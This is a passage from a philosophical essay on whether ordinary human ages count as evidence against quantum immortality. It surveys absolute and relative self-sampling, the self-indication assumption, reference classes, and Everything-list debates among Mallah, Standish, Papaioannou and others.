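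O'Brien accepts that no objective fact may settle the matter, and asks which attitude people could live with. In his story, humanity depends on a new kind of fusion reactor. Physicists then discover that the reactors should set off the destruction of everything within five minutes, yet they have been running for over twenty years. Eventually everyone agrees that many worlds is true and that only a tiny remnant of humanity's measure is left. He thinks the terror would fade and most people would come to expect survival. That seems psychologically right, but it is weak support for the expectation, because only the survivors in the story get to revise their views.

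### Regaining measure by forgetting

Turchin answers the measure reply differently, saying that a person's measure might not decline at all. A big enough world contains people who differ from one another only in a small detail, such as a phone number or a childhood memory. If they all forget that detail, their minds become identical, and on a theory that identifies people by their information, they become one person. If each possible version is equally common, losing one bit of memory doubles the person's measure, and losing a kilobit multiplies it by 2¹⁰²⁴, or roughly 10³⁰⁸.

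So a game of quantum suicide at even odds need not reduce the survivor's measure. Turchin imagines adding a laser that destroys one neuron in the survivor's brain each round, and supposes that this erases one bit. The bomb halves the measure and the laser restores it. In case (b), forgetting one bit a year would likewise restore the measure lost in old age. The curve would then be flat again, as in case (a), and ordinary ages are evidence against that case. A defender could say that these survivors will also have forgotten how old they are. Turchin considers someone who has forgotten his surname and his age and knows only that he is called Alexey. His state of mind might match that of any child with the same name. Such a person would not find himself to be very old, but it is doubtful that he is still the man who was once 80.

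Critics of quantum suicide often multiply a prize by the measure of those who receive it, so $10,000 with a 1% chance of survival is worth $100. Turchin argues that, by the same rule, a man with $100 who forgets a kilobit of memories becomes unimaginably rich because forgetting increases his measure, and that he could gain even more by hitting himself on the head with a stone. Turchin calls this obviously absurd for a human, though he thinks an AI that used the equation might make this mistake. He concludes that a decline in measure isn't enough on its own to dismiss quantum immortality.

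However, the fault may lie in the merging. When two people forget the one thing that distinguished them, there are still two brains having experiences. If one of them then dies, half of that experience stops. Forgetting changes how many of the brains count as "me", but it doesn't add any experience.

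## Whether the present moment may be treated as a random draw

The survival curve shows how a person's experience is spread over the years. It is evidence about immortality only if the person may treat the present moment as a random draw from all that experience. Members of the Everything list argued about this for years and named the two positions.

Under absolute sampling (the absolute self-sampling assumption, or ASSA), a person reasons as if their present moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, or from all those in their own life, with probability proportional to measure. Under relative sampling (RSSA), the person takes the present moment as given and assigns probabilities only to the moments that could follow it. The age objection needs absolute sampling, because relative sampling takes the person's current age as given.

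### Two reference classes

Mallah, commenting on the PhD thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wrote of two "long-opposed camps" and called absolute sampling correct and relative sampling "idiotic". Standish replied on 4 July 2000 that both camps applied Bostrom's principle that people should reason as if their present moment were a random sample from its reference class, but that they used different classes. Absolute sampling uses all of an individual's moments from birth onwards, and relative sampling uses the future moments next to the present one.

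Standish thought each class suited some questions, but he considered the absolute class the wrong one for asking what age to expect. On his reading, Bostrom's principle puts moments in the same class only if they don't differ in any relevant respect, and age is relevant here.

If he is right, the calculation from age fails. Suppose a woman of 34 compares her present moment only with other moments at 34. The chance that such a moment is at age 34 is 1 whether she will die at 80 or live for a million years. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies her odds between the two lifespans by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

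She can still learn from reaching each new birthday, but the factor of 1.04 for being alive at 35 shows how little.

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, gave a different reason for distrusting absolute sampling. In his example, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and will support your family if you guess correctly whether a ten-sided die lands on 0. If it does, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer, and all the copies give the same answer. Across the ten possible outcomes there are then 100 of you, 91 of them in the world where the die landed on 0. Absolute sampling therefore makes you 91% confident of 0, but guessing "not 0" supports your family in nine worlds out of ten. Dai concluded that people can choose well using the measures of outcomes, without such probabilities. Papaioannou objected the same day, 26 September 2007, that the scientist copies you but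 not your family, and that a selfish reward would change the problem. This seems right. The 91% would matter if each copy were betting for its own reward, and the age objection likewise concerns what to believe about one's own life.

In the same thread, the logician Bruno Marchal remarked that relative sampling formally implies immortality and absolute sampling does not. Death is not a moment, so relative sampling gives it no probability, and the probabilities of the possible next moments always add up to 1. Relative sampling in this strict form already contains Lewis's rule, so it can't independently support immortality. But a mortalist could also take the present moment as given and leave some probability for there being no next one, and would then reject both immortality and the argument from age.

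### The exchange of February 2009

When Mallah's paper appeared, Standish tried to show that its reasoning led to an absurd result. He wrote on 6 February 2009 that if measure falls as people get older, the argument predicts "that we should be neonatal infants".

Mallah replied the next day that Standish had overlooked the fact that branching divides a person's measure without reducing the total. He quoted a 2003 message in which Saibal Mitra, another member of the list, applied this to age. Mitra argued that any particular state at 30 has far less measure than a particular state at 4, but the total over all possible states stays the same if nobody dies. On this account, only death reduces a person's total measure. If nearly everyone reaches 80, the first year of life has a slightly bigger share than any other year, but still only about 1/80.

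On 8 February, Papaioannou asked the question described earlier, why he was an adult and not four. Mallah assumed a 10% risk of dying between 4 and 30. If these were the only two ages, the chance of being 4 would then be 53% and the chance of being 30 would be 47%, so being 30 would not be puzzling. Papaioannou also wondered whether an adult should feel their consciousness "more thinly spread". Mallah said no, because measure affects how common an observation is, not what it feels like.

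Mallah won this part of the debate. Standish had written in a book that the prediction was a reductio ad absurdum, but on 10 February he granted that the objection "may be overegged". He mentioned that infant mortality is still high in many places, though babies may not be conscious until their brains reorganise in the second year. This concession did not affect his main complaint, that the argument depends on absolute sampling.

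Papaioannou had meanwhile moved to the same complaint. On 9 February he wrote that if he had done something extremely risky as a child and survived, most of his measure would lie in his childhood, and a random pick from his moments would probably be a childhood one. But he objected that "random sampling of this sort is not how life works". He could not jump back into childhood, and his next moment could only be one that had the present moment in its immediate past.

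Mallah agreed that nothing random happens, and said this was why his paper distinguishes the different uses of effective probability. Papaioannou is right about what to anticipate. The age objection, however, is about looking back and judging which theory makes the present age less surprising. The two men were largely answering different questions, as Standish had warned in 2000.

Mallah and Papaioannou came closest to their real disagreement on 10 February. Papaioannou imagined two computers that run the same minute of somebody's experience, from 5:00 to 5:01, and then one computer that runs the next minute. Mallah said that a person who hasn't looked at the clock should give a probability of 2/3 that it is the earlier minute. Papaioannou answered that he does look at the clock, so he knows which minute it is, and would know even if the ratio of computers were 10¹⁰⁰ to 1.

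Both are right about this case, in which the person knows the set-up and learns only the time from the clock. Now suppose the person doesn't know whether the program will run for two minutes or a million. Mallah's method implies that seeing 5:00 favours the short program. For Papaioannou, the clock shows only that somebody sees 5:00, which is true in both programs, so it favours neither.

Mallah and Quentin Anciaux, a supporter of relative sampling, also disagreed about what the term means. Mallah said on 9 February that his constant-measure assumption was an attempt to state relative sampling in well-defined terms. If that statement were accurate, relative sampling would imply a flat survival curve, and ordinary ages would be strong evidence against it. But Anciaux rejected the idea that a moment has a measure by itself, and accepted only that one moment has some probability of following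 another. On his view there is no survival curve, so Mallah's dilemma between a flat curve and a falling one doesn't arise.

### A doomsday argument for one person

Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If 200 billion people will ever be born, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1/2, and if 200 trillion will be, it is 1/2,000. According to the doomsday argument, our place among the first 100 billion therefore favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000. The age objection is the same argument applied to the moments of one life instead of the order of births.

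Turchin finds it surprising that, after so many attempts to disprove the doomsday argument, people have revived it just to refute another weird idea. He thinks all the usual replies also apply to this use of it. His demand for consistency is fair, since someone who denies being a random pick from all humans, past and future, should explain why they are a random pick from all their own moments. But philosophers haven't agreed on how to refute the doomsday argument. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his 2002 book, Bostrom considers it inconclusive but says none of the easy objections refutes it.

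Günther Greindl raised a simple objection on the Everything list on 30 September 2007. A lottery winner can accept that winning was very unlikely and that it happened anyway. We know the odds in a lottery, but we don't know how observer-moments are distributed, so he thought we can't conclude anything from the one we are living. But a winner who doesn't know the odds does learn something about them by winning. If one ticket in 10 million wins in one lottery and half the tickets win in another, a winner who isn't sure which they entered should think it was probably the second.

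Treating the present moment as a random draw from one's own life can give the wrong probability. Suppose 1% of children die at 8 and everyone else dies at 80. A four-year-old treats the present year as a random pick from their own life. Being four then has a probability of 1/8 if the life is short and 1/80 if it is long, so the child raises their estimate of the probability of dying at 8 from 1% to about 9%. Yet only 1% of four-year-olds die at 8. The child has overlooked that long lives contain more years to pick from. If the year is instead picked at random from everybody's years, 99% of the years spent at age four belong to people who will reach 80.

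Mallah's argument doesn't make this mistake, because it compares a world where everyone is mortal with a world where everyone is immortal, so there is no mixed population in which to check the answer. Still, one might think that the extra years in the immortal world should affect the probabilities before anyone considers their own age.

### Weighting theories by their moments

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that makes them count. It says that one's existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers, or observer-moments, like oneself. Let the odds of a life of L years against one of 80 years be p to q at the start. Weighting each hypothesis by its number of moments changes them to

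p × L to q × 80

The person then notices that they are under 80. This has a probability of 80/L on the long life and 1 on the short one, so the odds become

p × L × 80/L to q × 80 × 1

which is 80p to 80q, or p to q again. The two steps cancel exactly.

For the million-year life, existing at all multiplies the odds on immortality by 12,500, and being under 80 divides them by the same factor. Someone who began with 50% confidence in immortality would rise to 99.992% and then return to 50%. The two factors cancel even without the constant measure assumed here. For any survival curve with a finite area, that area replaces L, and the result is the same because both hypotheses include the same 80 years of life before age 80.

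The method breaks down for an endless life of infinite total measure. The weighting makes the person certain of immortality before they look at their age, and an ordinary age then has probability zero. Infinity times zero has no definite value, so Bayes' rule gives no answer. A defender of immortality can say that the cancellation is exact for every finite L, so the prior is the natural limit. Critics cannot easily object, because the age objection also relies on letting a finite L grow.

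A more serious problem is that SIA has consequences far beyond age. *anthropic reasoning intro notes on bostrom*, a set of online notes, repeats the standard complaint that anyone who follows SIA must be certain that the universe is infinite, which is surely a question to settle by science rather than by noticing that one exists. Bostrom rejects SIA for reasons of this kind. A believer in big-world immortality may welcome the conclusion, but should be suspicious of reaching it so easily.

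The philosopher Michael Huemer draws the opposite conclusion to Mallah's. He argues that if the past and future are infinite, a person who lived only once would have had no chance of living in the present century, so being alive now is evidence of endless reincarnation. Jäger (2021) replies in *Immortal Beauty* that two effects cancel here too. Someone who lives in ten centuries out of a hundred, instead of one, is ten times as likely to be alive in this century but only a tenth as likely to find that this century is now.

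### Counting only moments like this one

Turchin also has a reply that doesn't need SIA. He thinks a person who knows the time should count only moments with the same time-stamp. Someone who knows it is Tuesday can't treat themselves as a random pick from everyone who exists on Monday or Tuesday, even if there are far more observers on Monday. Only "new born" observers, who don't yet have a time-stamp, could reason that way.

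This is close to what Standish said in 2000, and it has the same gap, because a fact we already know can still be evidence. Someone who draws a red ball from an urn knows it is red but can still use its colour to work out what else is in the urn. Turchin has to argue that age is different because a moment at 34 exists on either hypothesis.

Bostrom's chapter contains a defence of this step. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates two people, one with a black beard and one with a white beard, and on tails it creates only the one with the black beard. Each spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the light on. If all these hours form one reference class, someone knows they have a black beard in a quarter of the hours on heads and half of them on tails. Seeing a black beard then lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3. But if people compare themselves only with those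 who have the same information about their beards, a black beard is certain either way, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Bostrom asks why a person shouldn't use different reference classes at different moments, and sees no proof that this would be irrational.

Having a black beard corresponds to being under 80, and having a white beard to being over 80. Like the bearded people, a person of 34 and a person of 900 have different information about the question at issue. So Bostrom's approach seems to allow someone to learn nothing from being an ordinary age, though it doesn't clearly require this.

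The reference class can also be made too narrow. The narrowest possible class contains only moments that feel exactly like the present one, and *Anthropic Bias*, the book to which the chapter belongs, has a section on why that class "must be rejected". The physicist Page (2007) explains the problem in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*. Suppose a theory gets full credit for an observation as long as somebody somewhere makes it. In a large enough universe, almost every observation occurs somewhere, so almost every theory with a large universe gets full credit for everything. The theory favoured in the end is then whichever seemed most probable at the start, perhaps the simple theory that all possible observations exist. Page thinks our seeing a result must count more in favour of a theory on which a million observers see it than of a theory on which only one does.

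This is especially awkward for immortalists, who need a world in which almost everything happens. Suppose a measurement that should give "up" 90% of the time is repeated 1,000 times. Under many worlds, every possible record has an observer, including one with 500 ups. If only observers with identical records count, then seeing about 900 ups is no evidence for 90% over 50%, and a quantum immortalist loses the evidence for the Born rule.

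Relative sampling avoids most of this loss. Before each measurement, the person takes the present moment as given, uses measure to predict the next one, and checks the prediction, so laboratory physics can go on as usual. It is harder to answer questions about how the whole series began, such as whether a mind with these memories is more likely to belong to an evolved animal or to a brain formed by chance. For those, people need a reference class that includes moments unlike their own, and they have to explain why they may leave their age out of the comparison but not the temperature of the night sky. Standish's reason, that age is relevant to the question, isn't enough, because so is anything else people use as evidence.

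### People who don't know how old they are

The discussion so far has assumed that very old observers know they are very old. In 2007 Jesse Mazer, who found quantum immortality plausible, saw that it was incompatible with doomsday reasoning about his own lifetime. In a message to Dai's thread on 30 September, he could think of only one way to reconcile them. Immortal beings would have to keep having experiences in which they believed they had lived for a few decades. He suggested that uploaded minds might merge by replaying each other's entire lives, so that the lives of the earliest uploads would keep recurring. He admitted that this was perhaps "pretty farfetched".

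A plainer version of the reply is that no finite brain can hold the memories of an endless life, so the very old may have lost track of their age. Brent Meeker answered on the Everything list in September 2019 that he doesn't have to remember everything that happened in 80 years to know that he is 80, only his birthday. A million-year-old needs to remember a seven-digit number, and a hundred digits or so would be enough for 10¹⁰⁰ years. In an endless life, a person's age would eventually exceed any number a finite brain can store, but only after an enormous stretch in which the person knew they were not 34. People who have lost count of their years also don't find themselves at 34, with a school record and living parents, so the reply requires false memories of an ordinary life, not just missing ones.

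If the very old did have such memories, the age objection would fail, because a moment that seemed ordinary would be as likely in a million-year life as in a short one. Under SIA, the evidence would even favour immortality, because the long life would contain 12,500 times as many moments like this one and nothing would cancel that factor. Jäger reaches a similar result for someone alone in the universe who has to choose between living once and living infinitely often.

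He doesn't think it applies to us, because the number of conscious bodies in the world hardly depends on whether the same person occupies several of them. A million-year life divided into 80-year stretches, each without memory of the others, contains as much experience as 12,500 ordinary lives. If those lives would have existed anyway, counting them as one person's doesn't add any moments of experience.
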